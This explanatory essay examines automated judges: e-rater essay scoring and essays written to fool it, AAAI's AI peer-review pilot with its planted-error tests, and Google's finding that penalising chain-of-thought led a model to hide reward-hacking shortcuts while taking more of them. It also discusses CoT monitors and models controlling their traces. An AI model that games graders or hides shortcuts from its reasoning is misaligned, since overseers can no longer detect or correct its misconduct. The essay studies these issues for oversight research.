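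A single reader did better than e-rater on most measures, but the reader's lead on coursework fell from 0.07 to 0.01 when professors' marks replaced those of trained readers. Some of the readers' advantage may therefore come from a shared style of marking. Combining e-rater with one reader gave results close to those of two readers, which supports using the program alongside a person. None of these measures isolates reasoning, so the study is evidence about writing ability in general.

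E-rater was also weaker at the top of the scale, which the correlations don't show. Of the 38 students whom two readers placed in the highest band, 69% earned a 5 or 6 out of 6 on a typical piece of coursework, compared with only 29% of the 20 whom e-rater placed there. The numbers are small, but selective universities care most about this group.

### Essays written to fool the program

The students in that study had no reason to exploit e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to a summary by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within a point of the readers only 65% of the time. It was more likely to score an essay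 too high than too low. It gave its top score to some highly repetitive essays that people scored very low.

The experts set out to make the program fail, so the 65% is not an error rate for ordinary exams. The result shows that good agreement on ordinary essays can overstate how well a grader handles writing meant to fool it. Judges used in model training have the same problem.

Software can produce such essays too. The BABEL Generator, a research program, writes complex but meaningless prose that has scored well with e-rater. In 2018, ETS researchers reported on a filter that flags the generator's output. Critics replied that no candidate could run the generator in an exam room, but that coaching companies know e-rater's weaknesses and train candidates to exploit them. ETS has conceded that "clever nonsense" can fool such systems.

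ETS's main safeguard is human review. Later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues report in a 2014 chapter, also called *Stumping e-rater*. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes using e-rater's score as a "check score" against a human rater's. If the two differ by more than half a point, the essay needs another human reading.

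This arrangement can catch a careless reader or an essay that fools only the program, but not an essay that impresses both the reader and the program for the same bad reason. A low threshold also sends more essays to a second reader, which reduces the savings from automation.

Scoring errors may affect some groups of candidates more than others. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report notable differences between average e-rater and human scores for some demographic groups. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, quotes ETS's suggestion that memorised passages may partly explain a gap for essays from mainland China. Human raters may mark an essay down when they recognise memorised material as slightly off topic. If that explanation is right, a program that misses such passages gives coached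 candidates an advantage over those who wrote every sentence themselves. But a gap in averages alone is not enough to establish whether the program is too generous to a group or the human raters are too harsh.

Automated scoring remains important in large exams in 2026, but language models have weakened its assumption that good writing indicates good reasoning. In its discussion of AI-assisted writing, ETS explains that these systems often rely on grammar, style and organisation as indirect signs of reasoning. Students can now get clear writing from a chatbot without doing the reasoning themselves. Supervised exams can keep chatbots out, but people overseeing AI systems cannot avoid the problem, because every text the judge reads comes from a model that writes fluently.

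### AI reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviewers have to find flaws in long technical arguments, which is closer to what an AI overseer would want from a judge. Peer review is also under strain. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to assess them.

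*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the autumn of 2025, the organisers gave every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each, using computing credits donated by OpenAI. It examined five aspects of each paper in turn, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature, wrote a review and then criticised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

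The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Respondents considered 53.9% of the AI reviews useful and 20.2% not useful. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

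These comparisons have several weaknesses. Answering was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors wrote 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Some authors had just learned that their paper was rejected and could blame the human reviewers' scores, whereas the AI system gave no scores. The survey is therefore better evidence that people found the AI reviews helpful than that the AI reviews were more accurate.

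The answers about coverage are more informative for oversight. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The most common complaint in written comments was that the system judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

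Opinions cannot measure how many real errors the system catches, so the organisers also planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The table shows how often reviews identified the planted error, both for the full system and for a model given the same task in a single prompt.

| Aspect of the paper | Errors planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
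| Story (how the paper frames its problem and claims) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| **All** | **783** | **43%** | **64%** |

AAAI's result is better than Dycke and Gurevych's, whose automatic reviewers wrote much the same reports whether or not a paper's logic was broken. But AAAI tested whether a review named one particular error, while Dycke and Gurevych tested whether its criticism and scores changed. A review can mention a serious flaw among a dozen trivial ones without becoming more negative overall.

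The test also counted only the planted errors that reviews found, so a system that objected to everything would score well. The survey's complaints about nitpicking suggest that false alarms matter here. A language model decided whether each review had found the planted error, which is another possible source of mistakes. The stage that examined significance found 53% of the planted errors in that category, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%, so an overseer may want to keep the intermediate notes.

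Authors also have a motive to write for an AI reviewer instead of a human reader. Before the pilot, the organisers tested the system on papers containing material meant to manipulate it, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). They also ran it repeatedly on the same papers to check its consistency. Some survey respondents still worried that authors would tailor their papers to the AI system. A single conference can't show how much authors would do this, because they had little time to learn what would get a favourable review.

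Banning official AI reviews would not keep AI out of peer review. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. They also cite a 2024 study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and others that found AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. An official system at least lets organisers label the reviews and examine their errors.

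Other conferences have tried different arrangements. In January 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. The feedback covered about 4,500 papers and was visible only to their authors, so a mistaken criticism could waste an author's time but could not influence a reviewer directly. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, designed an experiment in which reviewers work with a language model under different levels of guidance, and senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. That removes one weakness of the AAAI survey, although the assessors may still prefer a polished review to a correct one. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026*, a study for a language-processing conference, compares the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their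 usefulness.

### When a grader penalises written reasoning

A model in training can adapt to a grader much faster than an author can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model then wrote less about shortcuts but did not stop taking them.

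Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Vincent Cheng quotes on the forum LessWrong, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

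To see how this affects a judge, suppose the model writes 1,000 solutions at each stage and initially takes a shortcut in 100 of them. Suppose also that the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, and that the model never mentions a shortcut it did not take.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
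| Shortcut not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Reasoning traces that mention no shortcut | 911 | 920 |

The true number of shortcuts has risen by a quarter, but a judge that reads only the traces would report a small improvement, from 89 to 80, and one that counts suspicious words would report a large improvement. The chance that the model took a shortcut when its trace mentions none has also risen, from 1.2% to 5.0%, so the same grade for such a trace is now weaker evidence of good conduct.

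If two solutions use the same shortcut but it appears in only one trace, penalizing that trace gives the other a higher score, and training reinforces the omission. A model can therefore learn to leave shortcuts out of its traces without intending to deceive anyone. Rewarding traces for sounding careful could have a similar effect, because the model could learn to describe checks without carrying them out.

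Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since ordinary reward hacking could have produced them. It is also an analysis of existing runs, and Google identified hacks by their typical features, so it may have missed unusual ones.

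Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Penalties would make the reasoning less useful for finding misconduct, which still occurs. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* had already shown how useful an unpenalised trace can be. It used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking while a more advanced reasoning model was training on programming tasks. GPT-4o was very effective when it could read the model's reasoning, and much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. This does not contradict Google's finding, because the monitor flagged reward hacking without penalising the model. If developers penalise the model when it is flagged, it can earn more reward by avoiding the words that trigger the flag.

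Keeping penalties away from the trace may not be enough if a model can already control what it writes there. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist when the model came out, so nobody relying on its traces then could have considered this result.
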